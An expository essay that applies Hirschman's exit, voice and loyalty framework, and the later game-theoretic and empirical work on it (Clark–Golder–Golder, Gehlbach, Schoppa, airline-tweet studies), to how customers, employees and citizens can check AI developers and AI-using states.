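# Exit, voice and loyalty as checks on AI developers and states

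## What Hirschman meant by exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert O. Hirschman, describes how people respond when an organization they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, an employee resigns or a citizen emigrates. Voice means trying to make the organization change, by complaining, voting, petitioning or striking. Loyalty is an attachment to the organization that makes someone slower to leave it. Economists in 1970 wrote mostly about exit and political scientists mostly about voice, and Hirschman thought each profession was neglecting half of the subject.

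Scholars have since applied the framework to migration, employment, political parties and public services. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, and states use AI models too. People who object to what these organizations do can leave or protest. Either response disciplines an organization if it leads managers to correct the conduct or refrain from it. Hirschman worked out the conditions under which this happens, mainly using examples from railways, schools and cars.

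### The Nigerian railways

The book grew out of a puzzle that Hirschman came across in Nigeria in the 1960s, while he was studying projects financed by the World Bank. The state railway ran badly and was losing traffic to trucks. It was even losing the groundnut crop, a bulky cargo that had to travel some eight hundred miles from the north to the ports, a haul on which rail should have had the advantage. Textbook economics predicts that a firm losing business to a rival will either improve or go out of business, but the railway did neither.

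Hirschman argued that competition from trucks had removed complaints about the railway without putting effective financial pressure on it. The railway's managers could count on the national treasury to cover their losses, so losing a shipper hurt them very little. The shippers whom late trains harmed most had the best reason to complain to the ministry, but they had switched to trucks. He supposed that if rail had been the only route to the coast, those shippers would have protested enough to force a politically difficult reform.

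Hirschman's explanation is plausible, but it rests on one case. He had no similar railway without truck competition to compare it with, and many monopoly railways have also been dreadful. The case does show that customers can have a good alternative and use it in large numbers without the organization getting any better.

In Hirschman's railway example, a shipper who moved from trains to trucks exited. Exit includes reducing one's dealings as well as ending them, so a merchant who sent half his crop by road had partly exited. A shipper who complained to the ministry used voice, which Hirschman defined broadly to include a private word with a manager, an appeal over the manager's head and a public campaign. *Exit, Voice, and the State*, a later article by Hirschman, draws the line more simply, between people who complain while remaining members or customers and people who take their business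 elsewhere. A shipper who kept using the trains out of attachment to the railway, when trucks would have served him better, showed loyalty. "Member" is a convenient word for anyone who can do these things, whether as a customer, employee, investor or citizen.

### Why departures often fail to correct an organization

Managers notice exit when sales fall or staff turnover rises. These losses help a firm recover only if they are large enough to notice and small enough to survive. If service deteriorates and one customer in a hundred leaves, the managers may not notice, or may blame the season. If most of the customers leave within a month, the firm may run out of money before anyone can fix the problem. Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns the managers, and inert ones, who keep paying while the managers look for the problem. The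 size of loss that alarms managers also depends on who covers it. Because the treasury covered the Nigerian railway's losses, almost no loss of traffic was large enough to alarm its managers, and any organization with a patient outside funder is in a similar position.

The number of people who leave also doesn't show why they left. In his article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, Hirschman (1974) contrasted the rich detail of a complaint with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". His example was day care for small children, which many American parents had begun to demand before anybody knew how to provide it well. Parents could not easily judge the quality, and providers were still learning. Providers learned almost nothing when a parent quietly withdrew a child, but a parent who explained what had gone wrong helped to invent the service. Hirschman expected voice to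 matter most where suppliers and users share this kind of ignorance.

When a price rises, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying, but when quality falls, Hirschman argued, the first to leave may be those who valued it most. His example was a state school in decline. The parents who care most about education, and who can afford to act on it, move their children to a private school. They are also the parents who would have noticed exactly what was wrong, gone to meetings and pestered the head. Losing some pupils may do the school little harm, but it also loses most of its competent critics, which harms it a great deal. The argument requires an alternative that is better, even if more expensive. Where the only alternatives are cheaper and worse, the people who care most about quality have the least reason to leave, so they stay and complain.

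Hirschman argued that some managers are glad to see their critics leave. He worried more about what he called the lazy monopoly than about the monopolist that exploits its customers for profit, which is the usual concern of economists. A lazy monopoly has little competition, and its managers prefer a quiet life to higher revenue. A small amount of competition helps these managers because it draws off the most demanding customers and leaves those who cannot afford to move or do not know how to object. He thought political rulers could benefit from their critics' departure in the same way. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and the region's governments were generous with asylum, a practice he called a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

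Competition can fail to correct a fault that all the rivals share, even when none of them is lazy. Suppose three carmakers all sell unsafe cars, and each year a tenth of every firm's customers switch to one of the other two after a bad experience. Each firm gains about as many customers as it loses. Its sales stay flat, so its managers have no evidence of discontent, while customers waste their effort looking for a safe car that no one makes. Hirschman noted that he had treated this in the book under the heading of competition as "collusive behavior", since the effect is the same as if the firms had agreed to ignore their customers. A customer who leaves over a defect peculiar to one firm does send that firm a signal, but a high rate of switching does not by itself show that customers have any power over practices common to the whole industry.

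The last difficulty is that people who leave an organization may still be affected by what it does. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town where most people attended the bad school, and that affects the town's workforce and politics. Hirschman argued that a member can stop contributing to a public good (something everyone in a place shares, such as clean air or an educated population) but cannot stop consuming it, and that the same holds for public harms. A member who expects to suffer the harm either way gains less by leaving, and so has more reason to stay and press for change. But the same reasoning can also keep people in their posts too long. Hirschman had in mind the officials who opposed President Johnson's Vietnam War policy but stayed in his administration because they believed things would be worse without them. Their colleagues learned to expect their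 objections and discount them. Hirschman thought American officials resigned too rarely, and that someone who leaves an organization because of a public harm can sensibly keep fighting it from outside.

### Whether easy exit drains voice

These arguments led Hirschman to argue in 1970 that the easier it is to leave, the less people will use voice. Leaving is usually quick and its result is certain, while complaining takes time and may achieve nothing. Voice is also a skill that people learn by having to use it, and it weakens where they can always leave instead. Hirschman revised this view after mass departures from East Germany in 1989 set off protests among those who stayed.

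Hirschman already recognized in his 1970 book that being able to leave makes people less likely to complain but gives managers more reason to listen when they do. He never worked out which effect is larger, or when, and theorists who later built game-theoretic models of his framework have studied the question.

Hirschman reported some evidence for the draining effect in 1974. J. S. MacDonald had studied emigration from rural Italy in the decade before the First World War and found that provinces with little emigration had strong socialist votes and militant labourers, while provinces with heavy emigration had neither. But MacDonald attributed the contrast to differences in land tenure and the organization of farming, which could have produced militancy in one place and emigration in another even if neither affected the other. Hirschman accepted the point about land but still thought that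 mass emigration had spared the Italian state a good deal of conflict.

Hirschman was more confident about people who have no exit. A standard model of elections predicts that two competing parties will both court voters in the middle, because the voters at the far ends have nowhere else to go. Hirschman replied that such people put unusual energy into voice for that reason. He cited the Republicans' nomination of Barry Goldwater for president in 1964 and the Democrats' nomination of George McGovern in 1972 as cases where the members farthest from the centre had prevailed. Voice succeeded without exit in both cases, but both parties gave their members formal power to choose a leader, which most firms don't give their customers. Both candidates then lost by a landslide, so these members did not get the government they wanted.

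The 1974 article also corrected an assumption in Hirschman's book, that people lose almost nothing by leaving unless loyalty holds them back. A manufacturer that has spent months teaching a supplier to make a special part would have to spend months teaching a new one if it switched, even if it felt no loyalty to the first. The exit cost is everything a member loses by leaving, including any loss from not having a good alternative.

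The other assumption was that voice is always a burden. It usually is, because everyone enjoys the result of a successful protest, including those who stayed at home, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. But the wave of protest in 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, persuaded Hirschman that taking part is sometimes its own reward. He thought this most likely where the public interest is at stake, so he predicted that customers would switch brands over a dull flavour but complain about a health hazard. He gave the example of shareholders, who customarily sold their stock when they disliked a company's management. When American universities came under pressure over pollution and racial discrimination at companies they held shares in, most kept their shares and pressed the management for change.

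Governments deliberately manage both exit and voice. Drawing on the political scientist Stein Rokkan, Hirschman observed that a state cannot survive unlimited departure or disruption, and cannot learn how it is doing if it permits neither. He then offered what he half-seriously called a theorem. Rulers may want to limit exit, voice and their own use of repression, but they can control only two of the three. Fidel Castro restricted voice in Cuba and wanted to avoid an all-powerful secret police, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of people leave. Stalin blocked both exit and voice, and ended up with repression on an enormous scale. His successors kept the borders shut but repressed less, and got more open dissent than they had planned for. Hirschman warned against relying too heavily on the theorem, because it holds only where people regard some other country as a tolerable home. Many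 Cubans felt that way about Miami, but he thought permission to leave would hardly restrain protest in Japan.

### Loyalty and silent staying

In Hirschman's scheme, loyalty keeps people in an organization long enough for voice to work. A loyal member puts up with a decline that would drive a less attached member away, and meanwhile looks for some way to influence the organization. Loyal members may still complain a great deal, and even threaten to leave. Loyalty is useful to the organization mainly when it is limited, because members who would never leave can't credibly threaten to.

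In a 1974 review, the political philosopher Brian Barry called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler" because one could invoke it whenever people failed to leave as predicted. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers loyalty only from the fact that someone stayed, but it loses its force if a researcher measures attachment separately, for instance by asking people about it before seeing what they do.

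Barry's other objection did more lasting damage. Hirschman had often written as though a discontented member picks either exit or voice. Barry pointed out that members face two separate choices, whether to leave and whether to speak, which together allow four outcomes. A shipper could complain and keep using the railway, leave without a word, leave and complain to the newspapers, or stay and say nothing. Hirschman's original scheme had no proper place for the last of these. Some later theorists have called it "loyalty", which is confusing because a person may stay and say nothing out of resignation, without any attachment to the organization.

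Hirschman came to accept that exit and voice are not mutually exclusive, as he states in *Exit and voice*, a dictionary entry (Hirschman, 2008). In 1974 he was already following a project by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband, who were compiling resignations from high office in the United States and Britain since 1900 to find out whether officials who left with a public statement of dissent fared differently from those who left quietly.

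Silent staying is hard to interpret. If an organization has few departures and few complaints, its members may be content, or they may see no better alternative and expect no one to listen.

### The members of an AI developer and of a state

An AI developer has several kinds of member, and exit means something different for each. One option in the table is an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the company that made it.

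| Organization | Member | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Customer: a person, firm or public body that uses its models | Cancel or cut back; move to a rival or to an open-weight model | Complain, petition, bargain over contract terms |
| AI developer | Employee | Resign | Object internally, sign an open letter, strike |
| AI developer | Investor | Sell shares; decline to invest again | Vote shares, file resolutions, press the board |
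| AI developer | Citizen who is not a customer | No dealings to end | Protest, petition, lobby for laws |
| State that uses AI | Citizen | Emigrate; avoid a particular public service where possible | Vote, petition, sue, protest |
| State that uses AI | Official or soldier | Resign | Object through official channels or in public |

One person can occupy several of these rows. An engineer at a frontier developer may also own its shares, subscribe to its models and vote in the country where it is based. She can leave one of these roles and keep the others, for example by resigning but holding on to her shares. Her neighbour, who has never used an AI model, has no job at the company or subscription to give up. If the developer's systems put him out of work or endanger his town, he can try to change what the company does, directly or through his government, or put up with it.

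## Formal models of whether voice works when people cannot leave

Hirschman left open whether the chance to leave weakens voice more than it strengthens it. Later theorists used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else decides, to study the question. They disagree most about people who have nowhere else to go. Some think an organization can safely ignore such people. Others think being trapped drives people to organize, and that organizations respond when they do.

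*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) argues that organizations can ignore people who cannot leave. It models a game in which a government has taken something from a citizen, for example by raising a tax, and the citizen chooses how to respond. The same game applies to a company and its customer. Hirschman mostly pictured organizations that get worse by accident and would want to know about it, whereas this model assumes that the organization did the harm on purpose and gains from it. The paper also defines exit as any change of behaviour that withdraws support, including voting for another party, moving money abroad or working less hard.

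### The moves and the payoffs

Suppose an AI developer starts training its models on documents it had promised a customer it would keep private. The formal model assigns a value of 1 to what the customer loses and the developer gains, and measures everything else in the same unit.

The customer can leave, stay silent or complain. If she leaves, she gets E and the developer keeps the 1. If she stays silent, she gets 0, and the developer keeps the 1 and also gets L, the value of retaining her. Complaining reduces her payoff by c, for the time, effort or risk involved. The developer can then give back what it took, which leaves her with 1 − c and the developer with L, or ignore her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave or stay, and c is subtracted from her payoff either way.

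E compares leaving with staying on the new, worse terms. If E is 0.2, leaving would recover a fifth of what the member lost. Leaving is better than staying silently whenever E is above 0, so a member with a positive E can credibly threaten to leave even if the alternative is much worse than what she used to have.

Clark and colleagues solve the game by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then each earlier one in light of what would follow. The customer makes the last decision, after the developer has ignored her complaint. She has lost c whether she leaves or stays, so she leaves if E is above 0 and stays otherwise.

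The developer can foresee this. If she would stay even when ignored, the developer gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her however valuable she is. If she would leave when ignored, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1. Clark and colleagues call an organization dependent on a member when L is above 1, and autonomous otherwise.

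The customer's opening choice depends on how she expects the developer to respond. If she expects it to ignore her, complaining would only lose her c, so she leaves at once if E is above 0 and otherwise stays silent. If she expects it to give way, she compares the 1 − c she would get by complaining with the E she would get by leaving. Voice therefore succeeds only when E is above 0, L is above 1 and E is no greater than 1 − c.

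### Four numerical cases

In all four cases below, complaining costs 0.3. The three middle columns give the customer's payoff from each opening choice.

| E | L | Complain | Leave at once | Stay silent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | She complains and the developer gives way |
| −0.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | She stays silent |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | She leaves at once |
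| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | She leaves, though a complaint would have worked |

When E drops from 0.2 to −0.1, the customer's alternative becomes only a little worse and she is worth as much to the developer as before, but she loses all her influence. Her payoff falls from 0.7 to 0, and the developer's rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Clark and colleagues regard this as close to a tragedy of politics, since the people with the worst alternatives would gain most from being heard.

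When L is 0.8, she has a usable alternative, but it does not change the developer's conduct, because the developer would get 0.8 by giving way and gets 1 by letting her go. The Nigerian railway was in a similar position, because the treasury made up the revenue the railway lost when shippers left.

The customer with an excellent alternative (E = 0.8) leaves without complaining, even though the developer would have given way. Clark and colleagues use this result to explain why wealthy parents who could force a state school to reform send their children to a private one instead. Her leaving is also bad for the developer, which gets 1 when it could have had 1.5. If complaining had reduced her payoff by only 0.15, she would have complained and stayed, ending up with 0.85. So an organization that depends on people with good alternatives has a reason to make complaining easy.

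L is specific to each pair of organization and member. A developer may depend heavily on its senior researchers and hardly at all on any one subscriber. The member's complaint need not be justified for the model to apply. Clark and colleagues point out that the government might have taken away an unfair advantage over other citizens, in which case people may applaud the government for ignoring the complaint.

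### Organizations that refrain in advance

A dependent organization has no reason to take a benefit that it expects to have to give back. Clark and colleagues therefore added an earlier move to the game, in which the organization decides whether to take the benefit. They also lowered the organization's payoff whenever the member complains, and assumed that E is below 1, so that the member would rather stay if the organization took nothing from her.

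If L is 1.5, the organization gets 1.5 when it does not take the member's benefit. If it took the benefit when E is 0.2, the member would complain and the organization would give it back, ending up with 1.5 minus the cost of the complaint. If it did so when E is 0.8, she would leave and the organization would get only 1. It therefore does not take the benefit in either case. When E is −0.1, it takes the benefit and gets 2.5. If L is 0.8, the organization takes the benefit whatever the member's alternatives, because it gets 1 if she leaves and 1.8 if she stays, compared with 0.8 if it does not take the benefit.

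Nobody complains in any of these outcomes. A member who can leave keeps her benefit if the organization depends on her, and leaves without complaining if it doesn't. A member who can't leave stays silent because she knows that complaining is useless. Clark and colleagues illustrate the silence of powerful members with Sweden's Wallenberg family, whose motto means "to be, not to be seen". The family reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s, so governments had good reason to look after its interests without being asked.

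The number of complaints is poor evidence of who has power. Clark and colleagues compare the problem to studying deterrence by looking only at international crises, which are the cases where deterrence had already failed. Studies that treat more lobbying as a sign of more influence make a similar mistake. It is also hard to tell how much an organization depends on its people. A government whose citizens are silent may depend on them heavily and ignore them only because they can't leave, as East Germany's did until a way out opened in 1989.

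The extended game suggests that it is better to look at the organization's conduct. If an AI developer hears little from either its largest business customers or its individual subscribers, a researcher could check which group's terms got worse over the years.

### When each side has to guess

In practice, organizations ignore many complaints. Clark and colleagues explain this by dropping the assumption that each side knows the other's position. A member who could leave may complain because she thinks the organization depends on her, and then find out that it doesn't. With E at 0.2 and c at 0.3, complaining is worth the risk if she thinks there is at least a 37.5 per cent chance that the organization is dependent. If she thinks the chance is lower, she leaves without complaining, and a dependent organization loses someone it would have made concessions to keep.

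If managers can't tell which complainants would really leave, people with no alternative can bluff by complaining alongside those who would, and both groups may succeed. An organization with L at 1.5 should give way if it thinks at least two-thirds of the complainants would leave, and one with L at 4 should give way if it thinks at least a quarter would. The requirement that E be above 0 is therefore strict only when the organization knows E. Clark and colleagues advise people without an alternative not to reveal this.

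That advice may be difficult to follow with an AI developer, because a developer that can see how often a customer uses its model, and for what, has a fair idea of how hard it would be for the customer to switch.

### Gehlbach's bargaining model

People with poor alternatives fare better in an earlier model by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) treats voice as organizing to bargain, as a trade union does. The organization's leaders control a policy, x, between 0 and 1. Members get x and leaders get 1 − x. If the members leave, they get q<sub>C</sub> and the leaders get q<sub>L</sub>. These add up to less than 1, so there is always some policy that both sides prefer to the members leaving.

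Members first decide whether to organize, which lowers their payoff by w. If they don't, the leaders make a final offer of q<sub>C</sub>, the least that will keep them from leaving. If they do, the two sides evenly split the gain from members staying, and the policy is (1 + q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)/2. Members organize when w is less than their gain over the final offer, (1 − q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>)/2.

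The table shows this calculation for an organization whose leaders would get 0.4 if the members left, and whose members can give up 0.16 to organize.

| Value of leaving to members | Do they organize? | Policy, x | Members' payoff after costs | Leaders' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

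In Gehlbach's model, members for whom leaving is worth nothing still win a policy of 0.3 by organizing, instead of 0. This is because Gehlbach assumes that leaders have to bargain once members have organized, whereas the government in Clark and colleagues' game can ignore a complaint. Gehlbach also assumes that members manage to organize whenever it would make them better off, though in practice organizing is often the hardest part.

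The model clears up a confusion in Hirschman's account. A better alternative gives members more leverage once they have organized. But it raises what they would get without organizing even faster, so they have less reason to organize. In the table, when the value of leaving rises from 0.2 to 0.3, members stop organizing and the policy gets worse for them, falling from 0.4 to 0.3. They are still better off overall because they no longer bear the cost of organizing, and the leaders are better off too. The change would hurt an outsider who had been benefiting from the members' efforts, such as a neighbour who suffers from the same policy but has no dealings with the organization.

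Gehlbach concludes that leaders always want to make organizing harder but may or may not want to make leaving harder. This agrees with Hirschman's suspicion that some rulers are happy to let their critics go.

Loyalty can hurt or help members in the model, depending on what it consists of. If it makes leaving painful, it lowers the value of leaving, as a tax on exit would. Reducing that value from 0.4 to 0.2 pushes members into organizing, but they end up with 0.24 instead of 0.4. If loyalty makes people more willing to work at organizing, it lowers w, which either helps them or makes no difference.

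The leaders' payoff when members leave also matters. Suppose leaving is worth 0.2 to members, and the leaders' payoff if members leave rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The members' gain from organizing shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, and they no longer find it worthwhile. Gehlbach mentions Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with long wage delays without striking. The delays were concentrated among employers that dominated their local labour markets and had little to fear from workers leaving. Gehlbach thinks this partly explains why the workers kept quiet.

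### The argument that trapped people organize

In *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political scientist Leonard Schoppa objects that these models leave out the most important part of politics, how people come to act together. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only groups that have already solved this problem or never had it. Schoppa thinks the solution often depends on how hard it is to leave.

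Schoppa relies on an account of collective action by Luis Medina, another political scientist. Joining a protest makes sense if enough other people join but leaves the protester worse off if they don't, so participation can settle near zero or at a high level, depending on what people expect of each other. A shock that hurts many people at once can move it from one level to the other. Medina's example is a dictator who wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. Nobody can do without water or find a cheaper supply alone, so people have no private solution to distract them from a common one. Schoppa adds that protests have often followed rises in the price of petrol. He also argues that protest depends on ties between neighbours and colleagues, which form where people stay put for years.

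Schoppa then explains why a ruler would respond before the protesters are strong enough to overthrow him. The ruler doesn't know how much people can bear, so he might double the price of water, then triple it, and pull back at the first signs of organized resistance. In this account, voice matters because it gives him this information. Schoppa cites research by Ahmed and Stasavage on agricultural societies, which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where they found it hard to judge how much tax the land could support.

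Combining the two mechanisms, Schoppa expects organizations to respond when leaving is very easy, because people can credibly threaten to go, and to respond most when leaving is impossible, because people organize. He expects the least response in between, where leaving is too hard to be a serious threat but the possibility of leaving still weakens the effort to organize, so people stay and keep quiet. This dip in responsiveness occurs because people can stay without complaining. If they had to choose between exit and voice, as in Hirschman's original scheme, everyone who stopped complaining would leave, and there would be no dip.

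This matters for policies that offer people more choice. The political theorist Mark Warren argued in 2011 for publicly funded choice among schools and other services, partly because people with few resources tend to stay silent when faced with a monopoly. Schoppa replies that most families can reach only a few schools or hospitals, and that a hospital that loses one patient and gains another from a rival has no reason to improve. He fears that people who might have fought a monopoly won't fight the oligopoly that such schemes would put in its place.

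Schoppa's argument is plausible, but he drew his curves by hand to illustrate it and did not derive them from a model or fit them to data. He asks for experiments and observational studies to test them. Warren's point about silence is also a serious difficulty, since many people who cannot leave never organize.

Some formal work supports parts of Schoppa's argument. Gehlbach's equations produce a dip in the policy that members obtain (from 0.4 to 0.3 in the table), although Schoppa says Gehlbach concluded that voice is powerless without exit. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) model complaints as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers. They find that voice is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets.

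Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, finds a dip for a different reason. In her model, the governments in a federation all gain if everyone keeps the rules, but each is tempted to cheat. They deter cheating by threatening to retaliate with rule-breaking of their own, which hurts all of them while it lasts. A government with a mediocre alternative to membership would never leave in good times, but it might leave when retaliation begins. To keep it in, the others have to make the retaliation milder, and then everyone cheats more. Exit options that are worse than a well-functioning union but better than a period of retaliation therefore leave every member worse off, and some make a stable union impossible. Bednar recommends that members with such options agree to make leaving as unattractive as they can.

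The governments in Bednar's model discipline one another and have no management to complain to, so her result is not direct evidence for Schoppa. It might apply to members trying to hold a strike together. If each could get a fairly good job elsewhere, they would have less to fear from angry colleagues if they broke the strike.

### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Clark and colleagues assume in their main game that the organization knows what it has done, what the member lost and whether she can leave, so it can't learn anything new from a complaint. Schoppa assumes that rulers often don't know these things. His assumption seems right for side effects, such as a model update that breaks a customer's software, but less so for a deliberate decision to use private documents.

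Schoppa and the rival modelers also differ over how far an organization's interests conflict with its members'. Schoppa calls the two rival models zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, though strictly they aren't, because in both models the organization and the member can gain by avoiding a departure. But in Clark and colleagues' game, the organization's only gain from returning the benefit it took is that the member stays. Schoppa, by contrast, has in mind governments that want the economy to grow and so have their own reasons to correct a policy that is ruining people.

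Clark and colleagues also assume that protest harms the organization equally whether or not it gives way, so the harm can't affect its decision. That is reasonable for a letter of complaint, but a lawsuit or a blockade usually goes on until someone settles it. Suppose that ignoring the protest does the organization extra harm, d. With E at −0.1 and L at 1.5, the organization gets 2.5 − d by ignoring the protest and 1.5 by giving way, so it gives way once d is more than 1, even though nobody can leave. A credible threat to continue the protest then replaces a credible threat to leave, though the protesters must be willing to bear the burden of continuing.

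Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hirschman would have called voting against the government voice, but Clark and colleagues count it as exit. By their definition, a citizen who can't emigrate may still have a credible threat of exit at the next election. Read this way, their result is that to have influence, members need something to withhold, such as a vote, money or work. This is easier to accept than the claim that people who cannot leave a country have no influence over its government.

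### Losing alternatives and losing the organization's dependence

Neither Clark and colleagues nor Gehlbach wrote about AI, so applying their variables to it is an inference. But their models separate people losing their alternatives from the organization no longer needing them, and either can happen to people who deal with AI developers or with states that use AI.

Losing alternatives lowers E. A customer's E could fall because rival developers close or fall behind, because open-weight models become much weaker than the best closed ones, or because moving software from one model to another becomes expensive. It also falls when every developer adopts the practice she objects to, since switching then gains her nothing. An engineer's E falls when few employers do comparable work.

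L falls when an organization stops needing a member. A developer that automates its own research needs fewer engineers, and one that wins a few very large contracts can afford to lose many small subscribers. A state that uses AI to do the work of officials and soldiers needs less cooperation from people. If it can also tax AI companies instead of wages, it needs less of people's money, much as oil revenue makes some governments less dependent on taxpayers.

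L can also fall because an organization cares less about the future, since much of a retained member's value lies in later payments. Clark and colleagues analyse a version of their game in which a government raises a tax on an investor who can leave. If the rate goes from 20 to 30 per cent, their condition implies that the government gives way only if it values next year's revenue at least a third as much as this year's. If the rate goes from 10 to 50 per cent, the threshold is four-fifths. AI developers whose managers believe that the next two years will decide the competition might put little weight on a customer's payments after that.

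These losses call for different remedies. The customer with E at 0.2, c at 0.3 and L at 1.5 complains successfully. If her E falls to −0.1, a usable alternative is enough to restore her influence. Rules that let customers move their data would help, as would a decent open-weight model. The alternative can be worse than what she had before, as long as it is better than staying and keeping silent.

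If L falls to 0.8, better alternatives don't change what the developer does. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 only means that the customer leaves with 0.6 instead of 0.2. A remedy would have to make the organization need people again, for instance through a law that only human officials may authorize certain uses of force. Or it would have to penalize the organization for ignoring people, whatever their value to it, as courts and regulators can. If both E and L have fallen, restoring one is not enough, because the customer leaves and nothing changes if L is still 0.8, and she stays silent if E is still −0.1.

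Theorists disagree about how the loss of alternatives affects people's influence. If a market with several leading AI developers shrank to one, Clark and colleagues' model implies that customers would lose whatever influence they had. Schoppa's argument implies that they might gain some, because he expects neither exit nor voice to work in an oligopoly of a few similar firms.

The theorists do not disagree in this way about what happens when leaders stop depending on their members. In Gehlbach's model, members give up organizing when their departure would hardly hurt the leaders. Even in Schoppa's examples, the trapped people have something the ruler needs, such as taxes, harvests or votes, and he makes his strongest claims about states whose governments must keep the support of the governed. None of these theorists describes how people could influence an organization that neither needs anything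 from them nor suffers from their protests. Automation that makes people dispensable therefore looks like a more serious threat to voice than a shortage of alternatives.

An organization that stops depending on one group often starts depending on another. Clark and colleagues argue that foreign aid can free a government from its own taxpayers while making it depend on its donors. Donors can then demand reforms, but only if they can credibly threaten to withdraw the money, and a donor that needs the recipient as a strategic ally can't. A government that buys from an AI developer could be in the same position as such a donor. The developer might depend on the government's contracts, and citizens who don't deal with the developer themselves might hope to influence it through their government. But if officials regard the developer's models as vital to national security, the developer can be fairly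 sure that they won't cancel the contracts.

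## Statistical studies of customers and workers

Economists have tested some of these predictions on airline passengers, telephone customers and employees. In the largest study of customers, Gans and colleagues checked their model of complaints against about 4 million tweets to or about US airlines. They asked whether people complain more when one firm dominates their market, and whether that firm has more reason to answer.

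### Why a dominant firm might answer complaints

Gans and colleagues' 2017 working paper models a market in which at least two firms sell identical products. Sometimes a customer gets worse service than she expected. She can complain, at some cost to herself, and the firm can choose whether to compensate her. She then decides whether to buy from it again.

If a customer dealt with a firm only once, the firm would gain nothing by compensating her for bad service, so she wouldn't bother to complain. Repeated dealings allow an informal bargain, which economists call a relational contract. The customer reports bad service, then stays if the firm compensates her and leaves for good if it doesn't. The firm keeps its side of the bargain as long as her future business is worth more than the compensation. She keeps hers as long as the compensation, B, at least covers the cost of complaining, C.

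The most that the firm will pay is

B = δ(p − c) / (1 − δ(1 − s)),

where p − c is the price minus the cost of supplying her, s is the chance that the service goes wrong in any period, and δ is the weight the firm puts on next period's money relative to this period's. Suppose δ is 0.9 and one flight in ten goes wrong. An airline that makes $10 on each flight she takes will pay up to about $47 to keep her, and one that makes $2 will pay up to about $9. If complaining costs her $20 worth of trouble, the bargain works only with the first airline.

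Prices and margins are usually higher where there are fewer competitors, so the model predicts more voice in concentrated markets. In Clark and colleagues' terms, concentration raises L, the value of keeping the customer, but hardly changes E, because the remaining rivals sell the same thing. The prediction can fail when there are very many firms, because they have no margin to protect. It can also fail when there is only one, because the customer has to come "crawling back" after an unanswered complaint, so her threat to leave isn't credible. Clark and colleagues would also expect this second exception.

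Voice should therefore do well in a market with a few firms, where Schoppa expects it to do worst. The two accounts differ over what happens after a customer leaves. Schoppa assumes that another customer takes her place, as in his hospital example. Gans and colleagues assume that everyone slightly prefers their current supplier, so a firm that loses a customer can't replace her. Schoppa's assumption seems closer to the truth where rivals share the same faults, as Hirschman's carmakers did.

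### Complaints on days with many delays

Gans and colleagues bought every tweet from August 2012 to July 2014 that named one of the seven largest American airlines. After they removed retweets and tweets about other things, such as the American Airlines Arena, 3.86 million remained. About 36 per cent came from users whose profiles named a home city with a major airport. They counted these tweets for each airline, city and day, and compared the counts with official records of how many of the airline's flights from that city left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled.

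The raw numbers are hard to compare across airlines because Delta had 158 late or cancelled flights on an average day in Atlanta, its main hub, while US Airways had about two there. Gans and colleagues measured both delays and tweets in standard deviations, which reflect how much each airline's figures in a city normally varied from day to day. Their regression also compares airlines in the same city on the same day, so neither a storm that delays every airline equally nor the growth of Twitter affects the result. It estimates how much the link between delays and tweets changes with an airline's share of the city's flights.

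The table shows how far tweets rose when an airline's delays were one standard deviation worse than usual.

| Airline's share of flights from the city | Proportion of observations | Rise in tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 48% | 0.063 |
| 15–30% | 35% | 0.076 |
| 30–50% | 12% | 0.117 |
| Over 50% | 5% | 0.154 |

The response to a bad day was more than twice as large in cities where the airline ran over half the flights as in cities where it ran under 15 per cent. The difference between the two lowest groups could be due to chance. All the effects are small, and delays account for less than one per cent of the variation in tweets that the regression is meant to explain. But the pattern also appeared when the economists used logarithms instead of standard deviations, and when they located people by phone position. The extra response in cities the airline dominated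 was larger for delays that it admitted were its own fault.

The cities where one airline runs most of the flights are mainly large hubs, such as Atlanta and Dallas–Fort Worth, and may differ from other cities in other ways. Discussing the paper at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, the economist Amalia Miller asked whether residents' age or education might explain some of the result (Miller 2016, *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty*, conference slides). Even in the most dominated cities, passengers could usually choose another airline for some trips, so the study can't show what people do when they have no alternative.

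The tweets alone also can't confirm the relational model. Passengers in Atlanta may complain more because they expect Delta to value them, or because they can't easily avoid Delta and can only complain. Hirschman considered the second explanation too. Distinguishing between the two requires looking at what the airlines did.

### How often the airlines replied

According to Gans and colleagues' online appendix to the final version, airlines publicly answered 21.4 per cent of all tweets and 35.7 per cent of those addressed to the airline's own account. These figures exclude private messages and emails, as well as US Airways, which had closed its account by the time the economists collected the replies.

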